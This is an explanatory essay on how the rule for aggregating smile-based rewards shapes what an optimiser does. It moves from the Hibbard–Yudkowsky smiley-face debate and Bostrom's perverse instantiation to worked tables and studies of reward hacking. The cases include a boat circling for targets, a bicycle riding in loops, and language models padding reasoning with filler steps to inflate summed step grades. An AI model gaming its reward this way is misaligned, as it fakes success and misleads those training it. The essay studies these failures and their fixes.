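# Sum, average, peak or duration: how the way a reward adds up smiles changes what an optimiser does

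## The instruction "more smiles" and how it becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from numbers that score the results of its actions. Its builders choose what earns a high score. If they want human happiness, which no instrument measures directly, they may settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Smiles are an obvious candidate because a camera can detect them. But many people smile at many moments, some faintly and some broadly, and the system needs one number. The builders must also choose an aggregation rule, the formula that produces this number. It might count the smiles, total their intensity, average that total across people, take only the most intense smile, or measure how long the smiling lasts. In everyday situations these rules mostly rank outcomes the same way, but their rankings differ when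 a powerful system searches widely for whatever scores highest. Philosophers face a closely related choice in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist.

### Rewards, returns and policies

Suppose a clinic puts a robot in its waiting room to make visitors smile. At each one-minute step, the robot does something (tells a joke, pulls a face, keeps quiet), and a camera then estimates how intensely the visitor is smiling, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot receives that estimate as its reward, the number that a learning system gets at each step and is trained to get more of. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, such as "tell a short joke every minute" or "tell a long story to anyone who looks bored". *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) formally defines a policy as a rule that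 either names one action for each situation or assigns each possible action a probability.

The robot collects many rewards during a visit, and comparing two policies takes a single number for each. That number is the return. In the standard set-up it is a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose the visitor stays three minutes. Short jokes bring a faint smile of 0.3 every minute. A long story brings nothing for two minutes and then a full smile of 1 at the punchline. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward, so the story returns more than the jokes, 1 to 0.9. With γ = 0.8 and the same smiles, the jokes return more, 0.3 + 0.24 + 0.192 = 0.732 to the story's 0.64.

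If visits never end, the sum of rewards needs a discount factor, γ, below 1. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) considers a constant reward R at every step. At γ = 1 the sum is infinite, so a robot receiving 0.3 per step forever has the same total as one receiving 1. For any γ below 1 the sum is R/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 an unending full smile, scored 1 per step, totals 10.

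An optimiser is any process that searches for the policy with the highest score, such as training or a program that tries every policy in a simulation. A claim about what a strong optimiser would do under a given rule is therefore a claim about which policy scores highest under that rule. Whether a trained system itself pursues its reward is a separate question.

Aggregation happens at two points. If three visitors are in view at once, the designer has to decide how to combine their smiles into one reward for that minute. The standard set-up then combines the rewards from successive minutes into one return by adding them. A designer who wants something other than a sum, such as the best single moment, has to define the reward accordingly.

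### Systems that learn from faces

Engineers have built machines much like the waiting-room robot. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a joke-telling robot named Reeti whose reward came from its listeners' laughs and smiles. Reeti chose among grimaces, sounds, three kinds of jokes and combinations of these. It learned by Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action and updates that estimate after every reward.

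*Learning via social awareness* (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve a program that draws sketches. A web app showed people the sketches while a webcam recorded them, and a neural network scored the intensity of their amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration. Because resting faces vary a lot, the researchers measured each person against their own average expression. This sensible correction also determines how people are compared, since someone who usually smiles broadly has to smile even more to register.

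People also change their facial expressions when they know those expressions matter. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 498 children and adults trained an agent to play a version of the video game Mario. Participants told to use facial expressions as feedback tended to exaggerate them, which made it easier for a model to predict whether the feedback was positive or negative. This helps in teaching an agent to play a game, but it is a reason for caution in measuring happiness, because the expressions became easier to read as they became less spontaneous.

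### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiley-faces

The idea of giving such a reward to a machine far more intelligent than people goes back to Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected laws like those of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, arguing that laws are always ambiguous and that a super-intelligent machine might search them for loopholes. He preferred to shape what the machine learns to value. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into a more complex machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy.

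Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan was lethal. In an email exchange in May 2003, he objected that a happiness drug would satisfy the machine's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never concluded that he should replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

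The best-known form of the objection is in a chapter by Yudkowsky (2008) for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether a machine with Hibbard's reward and enough power would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard saw a draft two years before publication and replied, in his first comments of 5 June 2006, that anyone able to build a super-intelligence could also build recognition of human expressions better than any person's, and that a tiny picture would not deceive it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) then argued that Yudkowsky's example was contradictory because its machine was clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

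Yudkowsky's answer, set out most fully in his essay *Magical Categories*, distinguishes between telling two things apart and sorting them as somebody else would. Any computer can detect that two images differ by comparing their pixels. Whether the second image belongs with the first as a "smile" depends on where the boundary of the concept runs, and the training examples leave that open. If the examples are three smiles contrasted with an assortment of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, a concept that includes molecular smiley-faces fits them as perfectly as one that excludes them. Greater intelligence does not settle which concept to use. In an email of 6 June 2006, he added that while the machine is weak it cannot make molecular faces, so nobody gets the chance to mark one as "not a smile". Once it can make them, a trainer's disapproval counts for very little against the number of faces it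 produces.

Hibbard also replied to this in his message of 15 June 2006. He argued that people agree on most classifications, and that a machine reinforced for agreeing with them will learn to classify as they do. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a molecular smiley-face is not a human being. Yudkowsky was right on the logical point, because the ability to tell things apart does not settle how to group them. Hibbard's appeal to consensus does supply that missing information, but the machine can then manufacture the agreement. Yudkowsky predicted that it would produce easily made copies of whatever it took to be a programmer approving.

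### The error that Hibbard did concede

Six years later Hibbard withdrew his proposal for a different reason. By 2008 he had restated the goal as the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He treated the error as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. He still held that the smiley-face argument was mistaken, and now called it moot. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, his paper from the same year, proposed a new formula intended to remove the motive to alter people.

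Later writers have sometimes merged the two errors. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that Hibbard's machine would mostly produce cheap animatronic figures that mimic emotion, and added in a footnote citing the 2012 note that Hibbard had acknowledged the flaw. But in that note Hibbard acknowledged a different flaw, that the machine would change real people until they were easy to please. The machine could do this without any mistake about what counts as a person or as satisfaction.

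The shortest version of the example is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which John Danaher summarises for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Programmers give a superintelligence the goal "make us smile", and it paralyses human facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. If they forbid direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the system reaches the stated goal in a way its programmers never considered and would reject. He granted that the machine might understand exactly what they had meant, but its goal would still be to make people smile, and it would use that understanding only to pursue that goal.

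### Recognition and aggregation

This dispute mixes two questions. Recognition is about what counts as a smile, as happiness or as a person, and aggregation is about how the recognised smiles combine into one number. An optimiser would have reason to tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiles only if each picture counted as a smile and each extra one raised the score. If the score were set by the most intense smile anywhere, one picture at full intensity would reach the maximum, and more pictures would add nothing. If the score were an average, more pictures would add nothing once every face counted was at full intensity.

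Yudkowsky himself described what happens when recognition is perfect. Near the end of *Magical Categories* he supposes that the machine has learned exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile, with no error at the edges. The machine then wires human faces into permanent smiles and starts to copy them. The wiring would pay under almost any rule. The copying pays only if the number of smiling faces matters. The other scenarios from this history divide in a similar way:

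| Scenario | Does the detector have to err? | What "more" has to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular smiley-faces across the galaxy | Yes | More faces |
| Human faces wired into smiles, then copied | No | Longer smiles, and more faces |
| Paralysed facial muscles | Only if a frozen smile is not a smile | More people smiling, or longer smiles |
| Deaths of unhappy people | No | A higher average |
| People altered so that they are easy to satisfy | No | Almost anything |

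In his original column, Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because that might reinforce behaviour that killed unhappy people. He thought a better model was a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy where it is needed. So he had already raised the aggregation problem in the column that became famous for a recognition problem.

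He returned to it in his message of 7 June 2006, where he asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the proposal with six conditions. The first is that the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning how to do so. Three others concern how it combines scores. It scores people after death at the lowest possible value, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. It combines the happiness of many people in some way, "such as by averaging", that gives it no incentive simply to raise or lower their number. It also weights unhappiness more heavily than happiness. The remaining two conditions ask for good models of individuals and of how they affect one another. Averaging, which the 2001 column had treated as a danger, is acceptable here because the condition about death is supposed to block the worst result. Yudkowsky compared the list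 to rearranging deck chairs and said that it had no bearing on his criticism. That is fair as far as his criticism goes, since no weighting scheme helps a machine whose model of a person is wrong. It is less fair to the problem as a whole, because in his own case of perfect recognition the machine still copies faces, which is what the third condition, on combining many people's happiness, is meant to prevent.

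Soares's version shows how easily a critic can assume an aggregation rule without saying so. He takes the goal to be many positive emotions, which makes it a count, and compares possible outcomes on three axes: how many human-shaped objects appear to be happy, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. The goal includes only the first axis. The highest counts come with very small objects, and the smallest objects that can imitate emotion have little or no moral importance. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that an optimiser will often set variables missing from its objective to extreme values. In Soares's account, patches do not help much. If the designers insist on real humans, the system drugs them, and if the designers forbid drugs, it targets the brain's pleasure centres, still maximising a count.

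Soares reads Hibbard's column to mean a count of smiles. Hibbard never specified a count, but the reading is natural because he gave no other rule and a reinforcement learner adds up its rewards by default. The choice of rule determines which variables the objective omits. A count omits how strong each smile is and how long it lasts, while a rule that takes the most intense smile omits how many people are smiling.

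The word "more" leaves open which of these rules to use. A waiting-room robot with a camera that never errs, told to bring about more smiles, could make one visitor smile six times instead of twice, get a second visitor to smile as well, turn a faint smile into a broad one, or keep a smile going for a minute instead of a second. Each of these is more smiling in ordinary English. The plural in "more smiles" suggests counting, but "make people smile more" does not favour any of the four, and Bostrom's "make us smile" mentions no quantity, although the machine in his example makes the smiles permanent. The clinic has little reason to care, because a funnier robot will probably do better in all four respects at once. It would have to choose if the robot found a way to raise one while lowering the others, for instance with a string of puns that drew a dozen brief smirks but no laughs.

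## Five ways to add up smiles, and one example on which they all disagree

Let s(i,t) stand for the intensity of being i's smile at time t, on a scale from 0 (no smile) to 10 (the broadest smile). Every rule needs a roster, the list of beings whose smiles are included, and a time window, the period over which they are included. The count and duration rules also need a threshold θ (theta), the intensity above which a face counts as smiling.

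| Rule | Formula | Further choices |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Σᵢ (number of unbroken stretches of time with s(i,t) > θ) | Threshold; how long a pause separates two smiles |
| Total | Σᵢ ∫ s(i,t) dt | Where the scale has its zero |
| Average | Total ÷ Σᵢ hᵢ, where hᵢ is the number of hours i spends on the roster | Whether to divide by person-hours or by people |
| Peak | The largest s(i,t) for any i at any t | Whether one person's best moment is enough |
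| Duration | Σᵢ (hours with s(i,t) > θ) | Threshold; whether two people smiling at once count double |

The sign Σᵢ means a sum over everyone on the roster. The integral ∫ adds up intensity over time, so a steady smile contributes its intensity multiplied by its length. Suppose the roster has only one person, who smiles once in a ten-hour window, at intensity 3 for two hours. The count is then 1, the total is 6, the average is 0.6 per hour, the peak is 3 and the duration is 2 hours.

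The rules also require different measurements from the camera. For count and duration, it only has to detect whether a smile is above the threshold. For peak, it has to rank smiles by intensity. Total and average require more than a ranking because they add intensities together. Two hours at intensity 2 and one hour at intensity 4 give the same total, which makes sense only if a 4 is twice as much smiling as a 2. Smiling has no natural unit we could use to check this.

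### Ten hours and five options

Suppose an optimiser has ten hours, starts with four people and can choose among five options:

- **A.** Each of the four smiles ten times, for 0.1 hour at intensity 3.
- **B.** The group grows to 30, and each person smiles once, for 1 hour at intensity 4.
- **C.** Three people are removed, and the one who is left smiles once, for 5 hours at intensity 6.
- **D.** One of the four smiles for half an hour at intensity 10, and the other three never smile.
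- **E.** All four smile for the whole 10 hours at intensity 1.

The threshold is 0.5. The newcomers in B are on the roster for all ten hours, and the three people removed in C are off it from the start. B's total is 30 × 1 × 4 = 120, and dividing by its 300 person-hours gives an average of 0.4. C's total is 5 × 6 = 30, but it has only 10 person-hours, so its average is 3. The table gives all the scores, with the highest in each column in bold.

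| Option | People | Count | Total | Average per person-hour | Peak | Duration in person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: many short smiles | 4 | **40** | 12 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| B: many people | 30 | 30 | **120** | 0.4 | 4 | 30 |
| C: one person left | 1 | 1 | 30 | **3** | 6 | 5 |
| D: one intense smile | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.125 | **10** | 0.5 |
| E: a constant faint smile | 4 | 4 | 40 | 1 | 1 | **40** |

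Each rule has a different winner, and an option that is best under one rule can be worst under most of the others. D has the highest peak but the lowest total, average and duration, and it ties with C for the lowest count. The scores don't show how the three people in C were removed. The average would be 3 whether they went home or died.

B and C require the power to change who is in the group, which a joke-telling robot in a waiting room hardly has. If it can choose only among A, D and E, then E is best on total, average and duration, A on count and D on peak. The five measures then lead to three different choices instead of five.

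### Settings that change the winner

The settings within a rule can also change which option wins. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 excludes E's faint smiles, so its duration falls from 40 to 0 and B has the longest. At 3.5, A's smiles are excluded as well, and B also has the highest count. At 5, C has the longest duration, and at 7 only D's half-hour smile is left, so D wins on both count and duration. A designer might raise the threshold for a purely technical reason, such as a camera that often mistakes a resting face for a faint smile.

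How long a pause must be to separate two smiles matters in the same way. Suppose A's ten smiles come hourly, with 54 minutes between one and the next. If the software counts smiles less than an hour apart as one, A's count drops from 40 to 4 and B wins.

If the time window is shortened to the first hour, and the smiles in the other four options all begin at the start of that hour, B has the highest count, total and duration, C has the highest average and D has the highest peak. A and E don't rank highest on any measure, because repetition and persistence take longer to add up.

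An average depends on what the total is divided by. Dividing by people and dividing by person-hours give the same ranking if everyone is present for the whole window, but they can disagree when people come and go. If the three people in C left after five hours, there would be 25 person-hours, and C's average of 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 per person-hour would still beat E's 1. But four people would have been present at some point, so C would score 7.5 per person, below E's 10. A designer could also divide by only the time people spend smiling, which gives the average intensity of a smile, and D wins with 10.

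Peak and duration also need a rule for combining several people. Peak here is the best moment anyone has. If the designer averaged each person's best moment instead, D would fall to 2.5 and C would win with 6. Duration here is the total of everyone's smiling time. If it were the clock time during which at least one person was smiling, B could tie with E at ten hours by having its 30 people smile in turns, three at a time.

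The total also depends on where the scale puts zero. Lowering every reading by 1, so that an unsmiling face scores −1 instead of 0, reduces the total by 1 for every person-hour. B drops from 120 to −180 and becomes the worst option, while C, at 20, becomes the best. The averages all fall by 1 and keep their order. When the reward is the total, this seemingly minor calibration choice determines whether adding 26 people who smile for one hour in ten is the optimiser's best option or its worst.

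### When total and average agree

A, D and E keep the same four people for the same ten hours. Their order from best to worst is E, A, D by both total and average. The two measures always give the same order when the options have the same people and the same hours.

The proof is short. With n people and a window of T hours, every option has M = nT person-hours. For any two options X and Y,

average(X) = total(X) ÷ M and average(Y) = total(Y) ÷ M.

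M is positive and the same for X and Y, so dividing both totals by M doesn't change which is larger. Therefore, average(X) > average(Y) exactly when total(X) > total(Y). The same argument holds if we divide by n instead of M. It also holds when we are uncertain how people will react, because the expected average is the expected total divided by M.

The two rules can disagree only if M differs between options. Suppose X has a higher total than Y and all the totals are positive. Y then has the higher average exactly when the ratio of X's person-hours to Y's is greater than the ratio of their totals. B has 4 times C's total but 30 times its person-hours, so C has the higher average. B has 10 times A's total but only 7.5 times its person-hours, so B beats A on both total and average.

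Total and average give the same ranking if the roster always consists of the original four people, and anyone removed scores 0 from then on. B's total falls from 120 to 16 because its 26 newcomers no longer count. C's total is still 30, but its average falls from 3 to 0.75 because the three people removed stay in the denominator. Both measures now rank the five options E, C, B, A, D, from best to worst.

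Hibbard's 2006 conditions use averaging as an example of a rule that gives the machine no reason to change the number of people. Averaging achieves this only if the roster is fixed, and then a total works equally well, so switching from one to the other changes nothing. If the roster can change, switching from total to average removes the reward for adding people who smile a little and creates one for removing people who smile less than the rest. Hibbard's condition about scoring the dead is closer to what is needed, because it keeps them in the denominator.

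A mean's denominator can depend on the number of time steps as well as the number of people. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a learning system can compute various aggregation rules one reward at a time. In its toy example, the choice between sum, mean and maximum changes which of three paths is best. A sum or a maximum needs one running number, while a mean needs both the sum and the number of rewards so far, and a policy can affect both. Suppose a run's first reward is 1 and its second would be 0.5. Stopping after the first gives a mean of 1 and a sum of 1, while continuing gives a mean of 0.75 and a sum of 1.5. If the system can end its own run, the mean therefore favours stopping and the sum favours continuing. If every run has the same number of steps, the two rules rank runs the same way.

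### Counting the "ha"s

Engineers who build systems that learn from smiles or laughter also have to make these choices, often in a line or two of their method. For example, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained open-ended chatbots on signals in what people typed back, including laughter, which they measured by counting the "ha"s in the user's reply. The learning method then took the discounted sum of these rewards over the conversation.

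Leaving the discount aside, this rule gives one "hahaha" a score of 3, the same as "ha" in three separate replies. It counts laughs if each "ha" is a laugh. But if the whole "hahaha" is one laugh, the number of "ha"s is a rough measure of its size, and the rule is closer to a total.

Jaques and colleagues trained eight versions of the chatbot, each on a different single reward, using a stored batch of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. Paid online workers then talked to the new versions and rated them on five seven-point scales. The version trained on laughter scored 12.98 out of 35, the second-lowest result. The version trained on whether users' replies expressed positive or negative feeling scored highest, at 15.40. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that laughter makes a poor reward. On empathy alone, the laughter version scored 3.20, nearly matching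 the best version's 3.23. Laughter was also extremely rare in the conversations, so a count of it is zero almost everywhere and gives a learning system little to learn from.

### Averages over a look, a joke and a conversation

The sketching experiment in *Learning via social awareness* scored each sketch by the average intensity of each expression while the viewer looked at it. A burst of laughter at intensity 10 that fills one second of a ten-second look is worth the same as a faint smile of 1 that lasts throughout. If the viewer has the same burst but looks for twice as long, the sketch gets half the score. The researchers acknowledged that the average ignored how expressions changed over time and suggested that a better system would match expressions to the moments when the sketch was being drawn.

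The average was still informative. The researchers collected reactions from 28 people to 334 sketches and trained the program to produce drawings meant to bring more amusement and contentment and less sadness and concentration. New viewers showed significantly more amusement and less sadness at these drawings than at the original program's sketches. In a separate test, people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times. But people also smiled at the idea of a machine drawing or at their own face on the screen. Comparing viewers with their own average removes such smiles only if they are constant.

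Reeti, the joke-telling robot, learned from two averages with different denominators. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to shape the humor of a robot*, defined its reward for each joke, sound or grimace as

R = ½ (average smile) + ½ (average laughter).

The smile average covers every reading from the punchline to the end of the robot's action. The laughter average leaves out readings without laughter, because the researchers wanted to give laughs more weight. Their software took 2.5 readings per second, so the four seconds after a punchline yield ten. A listener who laughs at 0.8 for one reading and then falls silent gets a laughter average of 0.8, while one who laughs at 0.7 for all four seconds gets 0.7. If the average included silent readings, the first listener would score only 0.08 and rank below the second. The laughter half of the reward therefore does not measure how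 long people laugh.

Weber and colleagues averaged the software's confidence that it had detected a smile or a laugh, using it as a stand-in for intensity because it could be computed quickly enough while the robot was performing. But the confidence score can be higher for a quiet, unmistakable laugh than for a loud one that sounds like a shout, so the scores may not be comparable as measures of intensity, which an average requires.

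They also had to choose a time window. Other researchers had found that reactions to a joke usually peak just after the punchline, so they started the window then. Some listeners laughed before it started. Others got the joke so late that the robot had already begun its next action, although Weber and colleagues thought this happened too rarely to do much harm.

The researchers tested the robot on 24 students, who each had one session with the learning version and one with a version that chose at random. Across both sessions, they found no effect of learning on amusement. In the first session alone, the 12 people who met the learning robot scored significantly higher than the 12 who met the random one. The evidence is limited, because the measure of amusement was the same reward that the robot was learning to increase. Participants rated the random robot as funnier on some questions, which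 the researchers attributed to its greater variety. Averaging the reaction to each action does not reward variety itself.

The newest of these systems uses no human listeners. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a language model to be good-humoured in conversations about shared office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet. A second language model played the partner, and a third acted as the audience, continuing the conversation after each reply. The humour part of the reward came from the probability that this continuation would begin with laughter. Larson combined it with terms for staying on topic and avoiding repetition, then averaged the result over the replies in a session. In the main test of the final version, every session ran for its full ten turns, so a sum would have ranked those sessions in the same order.

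What goes into the average matters more here than the averaging. For testing, Larson scored the laughter after each reply as

max(L + 18.4, 0) ÷ 18.4,

where L is the natural logarithm of the probability of laughter. Certain laughter scores 1, and a probability of about one in a hundred million or less scores 0. Because the scale is logarithmic, a probability of one in ten thousand already scores 0.5. Two replies with that tiny chance of a laugh average 0.5, and so does a pair in which one reply is certain to get a laugh and the other has practically no chance. In expected laughs, the second pair is 5,000 times better. The formula favours raising hopeless replies to slightly less hopeless ones as much as it favours turning a possible laugh into a certain one.

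The overall test score contains several aggregation rules at once:

C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B.

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, and T is the average laughter score. S is the worst case of self-repetition in the session, so it works as a peak. B is a veto, equal to 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise. After the final round of training, the average of C over 1,000 sessions rose from 0.652 to 0.742, mostly because the number of sessions scoring zero fell from 184 to 110. Among the sessions that scored above zero, the average rose only from about 0.80 to 0.83. Laughter had the largest weight in the training reward, but its score rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. He did not measure whether people found the model any funnier.

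Even with a single artificial listener, it was hard to control whose laughter entered the score. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply typically made the audience model about 580 times as likely to laugh. When the partner laughed, the trained model's score for its next reply rose by 0.102, eleven times the improvement from the final round of training. Larson therefore removed laughter from both speakers' words before the audience model read them. This caught the expressions on his list but missed a few emoji and the emoticon "xD". He tried these as deliberate tests of the reward, and found no sign that the trained model had learned to use them.

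### Time spent smiling, and a whole room

The best example of a duration rule comes from *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile* (Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan, 2015), a study of 13 pairs of mothers and infants. It used inverse optimal control, a method that infers from behaviour the goal it serves best. The researchers modelled how each mother responded to her infant's smiles. They then calculated the infant's best timing for each of four possible goals and compared it with the infant's actual timing. For 11 of the 13 infants, the goal that best matched their behaviour was maximising the time during which the mother smiled and the infant did not. For 10 of the mothers, it was maximising the time both smiled together. The method treats a smile as either on or off, so a broad smile counts no more than a faint one.

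An infant pursuing this goal can't just keep a straight face, because a mother who smiles alone for long will probably stop. The best strategy is to smile back briefly, giving up a little time in the desired state now to get more of it later. Ruvolo and colleagues programmed the infants' timing into a childlike robot called Diego-San and had 32 students interact with it for three minutes at a time. The students spent more time smiling alone with this program than with three others, including one that mirrored their expressions. But their opinion of the robot rose with the time that they and the robot smiled together, and with no other combination of smiling and not smiling.

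All these systems scored one listener at a time, so their designers never had to combine the smiles of people sharing a room. Researchers working with a robot comedian did, because it performed for live audiences. According to KOIN, a television station in Portland, Oregon, they recorded the audience and scored each joke by whether people laughed in chorus, in scattered places, singly or hardly at all. Waiting for the laughter to subside before starting the next joke helped the robot most over whole performances. The four categories measure how widely laughter spread but not how long it lasted, so a short laugh from the whole room outscores a long laugh from one person.

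## Counting smiles: rewarding repetition and splitting

A count goes up only when a smile starts. Once the visitor in the clinic's waiting room is smiling, the robot earns nothing more until that smile ends and another begins, so it can earn more by interrupting smiles. How many smiles it can count depends on the detector. If the camera takes 2.5 readings per second, as Reeti's software did, and a single reading below the threshold ends a smile, then ten minutes of unbroken smiling counts as 1. If the smile instead starts and stops on alternate readings, the count is 750, although the person smiles for only half the time. In general, if a smile must last m seconds to register and a pause must last p seconds to separate two smiles, the highest count possible in T seconds is about T/(m + p).

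Real faces don't switch that fast, so the robot can gain by being unpleasant. Suppose a joke takes 10 seconds and the smile takes another 20 to fade by itself. The robot gets one smile every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. If a rude remark ends the smile in 2 seconds, a joke followed by an insult takes only 12 seconds, and the robot gets 300 smiles an hour. The count has no term for annoyance, so the insult doesn't lower the reward. Hibbard's condition that unhappiness should weigh more than happiness would penalise displeasure only when it shows, so the robot could still bore the visitor until their face went blank without penalty.

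### What a loop earns

The joke and the insult form a loop because together they leave the visitor roughly as before, so the robot can repeat them. If each loop takes c steps and earns the robot 1, it earns about T/c in a run of T steps. Suppose the designer also gives a single bonus B for finishing the job, and finishing ends the run. The robot then earns more by looping for the whole run than by finishing at once if T > cB. With a loop of 4 steps and a bonus of 100, the run must be longer than 400 steps. Doubling the bonus only doubles this threshold, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every length of run.

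The optimiser may still be able to get the bonus. If it can finish later, its best strategy is to loop until it has just enough time left to finish, and then finish. With no deadline and no discount, another loop always adds 1, so there is no best time to stop.

A discount changes this, because waiting makes the bonus worth less. Postponing it by one loop gains γ^(c−1) and loses B(1 − γ^c), so looping pays if

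B < γ^(c−1) ÷ (1 − γ^c).

For a loop of 4 steps, the right-hand side is about 25 at γ = 0.99 and about 250 at γ = 0.999. A bonus of 100 is therefore worth more than the loop at γ = 0.99 but less at γ = 0.999. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the system plan further ahead can create the problem by accident.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes one of the two best-known cases, in which an agent was trained to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote the paper's account of what went wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning a reward on part of each lap and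 no penalty on the rest.

The other case involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

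### Taking the reward back on the way round

The bicycle's reward for riding towards the goal was a shaping reward, an extra payment meant to guide a learner that would otherwise earn little until it reached the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when such payments are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close it is to the goal. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns the extra reward

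F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, this is simply the change in potential. A loop through the states s₁, s₂, …, s_c and back to s₁ earns

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s_c)] = 0,

because every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle that has four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last. Ordinary moves give a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 to every forward move, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 every two moves, and the bicycle gets more reward by continuing to do this than by reaching the goal. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a backward move loses the 3 that the forward move gained. Going forward and back then gives a total of −2, the same as before the designer added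 anything.

The guarantee covers all behaviour, including behaviour that never returns to the same state. Adding F lowers the best return available after each action by Φ(s), where s is the state the agent is in when it acts. This reduction is the same for every action in that state, so the best action doesn't change. Without a discount, the proof also requires every run to end in a final state that yields no more reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives a converse, that without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, will preserve the best policy.

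DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's circling in the same way, as the result of a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That explanation fits the bicycle better than the boat. In OpenAI's account, the boat earned the game's own score by hitting targets and got no direct reward for getting round the course. Potential-based shaping would have preserved the best policy for the original reward, but that reward already favoured circling in the lagoon, so the designers would first have had to reward finishing.

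### Language models paid by the step

The same problem now appears in training language models to reason. A developer can reward a model only for a correct final answer, or can also use a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of the solution. The grades are meant as hints, but if training adds them up, each extra step earns extra reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, using the MATH benchmark. When they added step grades to the reward for correct answers, the solutions grew longer and had more steps, but accuracy was lower than with the reward for correct answers alone. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, begins with five sensible steps whose grades total 4.78. It ends with steps such as "ready", "nothing" and an emoji,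 with grades of 0.12 to 0.20 each. The return was 146.42. Since a grade can't exceed 1, well over a hundred further steps must have contributed. The grader gave the filler low grades, but any grade above zero increased the return.

In a separate check, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense steps or repeats of one intermediate step. The padded versions had far higher summed grades than the originals. The researchers proposed two repairs. Clip replaces each grade r with min(r − η, 0) for a chosen threshold η. Steps graded below η get a negative reward and all others get zero, so padding can't add to the return. Delta rewards each step with the difference between the grades of neighbouring steps. As with potentials, the middle terms cancel, so the sum no longer grows with the number of steps. Both repairs stabilised training in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

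Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the adding up of step scores itself. Their grader gave negative scores to wrong steps. Steps in which the model planned its approach scored well, while its attempts to carry out the plan often lost points. Training on the sum made planning more likely and solving less likely, until the model only planned, which is a different failure from padding. Cheng and colleagues also argue that a sum becomes excessive as the number of steps grows, but they base this on their analysis of the formula, not on the failure they observed.

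Their alternative scores a solution by its worst step. If the grades are r₁ to r_n, the aim is to maximise

min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n).

Each step up to and including the worst one receives the lowest grade as its return, and later steps receive 0. For example, a solution with grades of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 has a sum of 2.1 and a minimum of 0.4. Ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 11.1 but leave the minimum at 0.4. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The implementation multiplied each grade by a weight that is much larger for low grades, so that ordinary code for adding rewards produced roughly the minimum.

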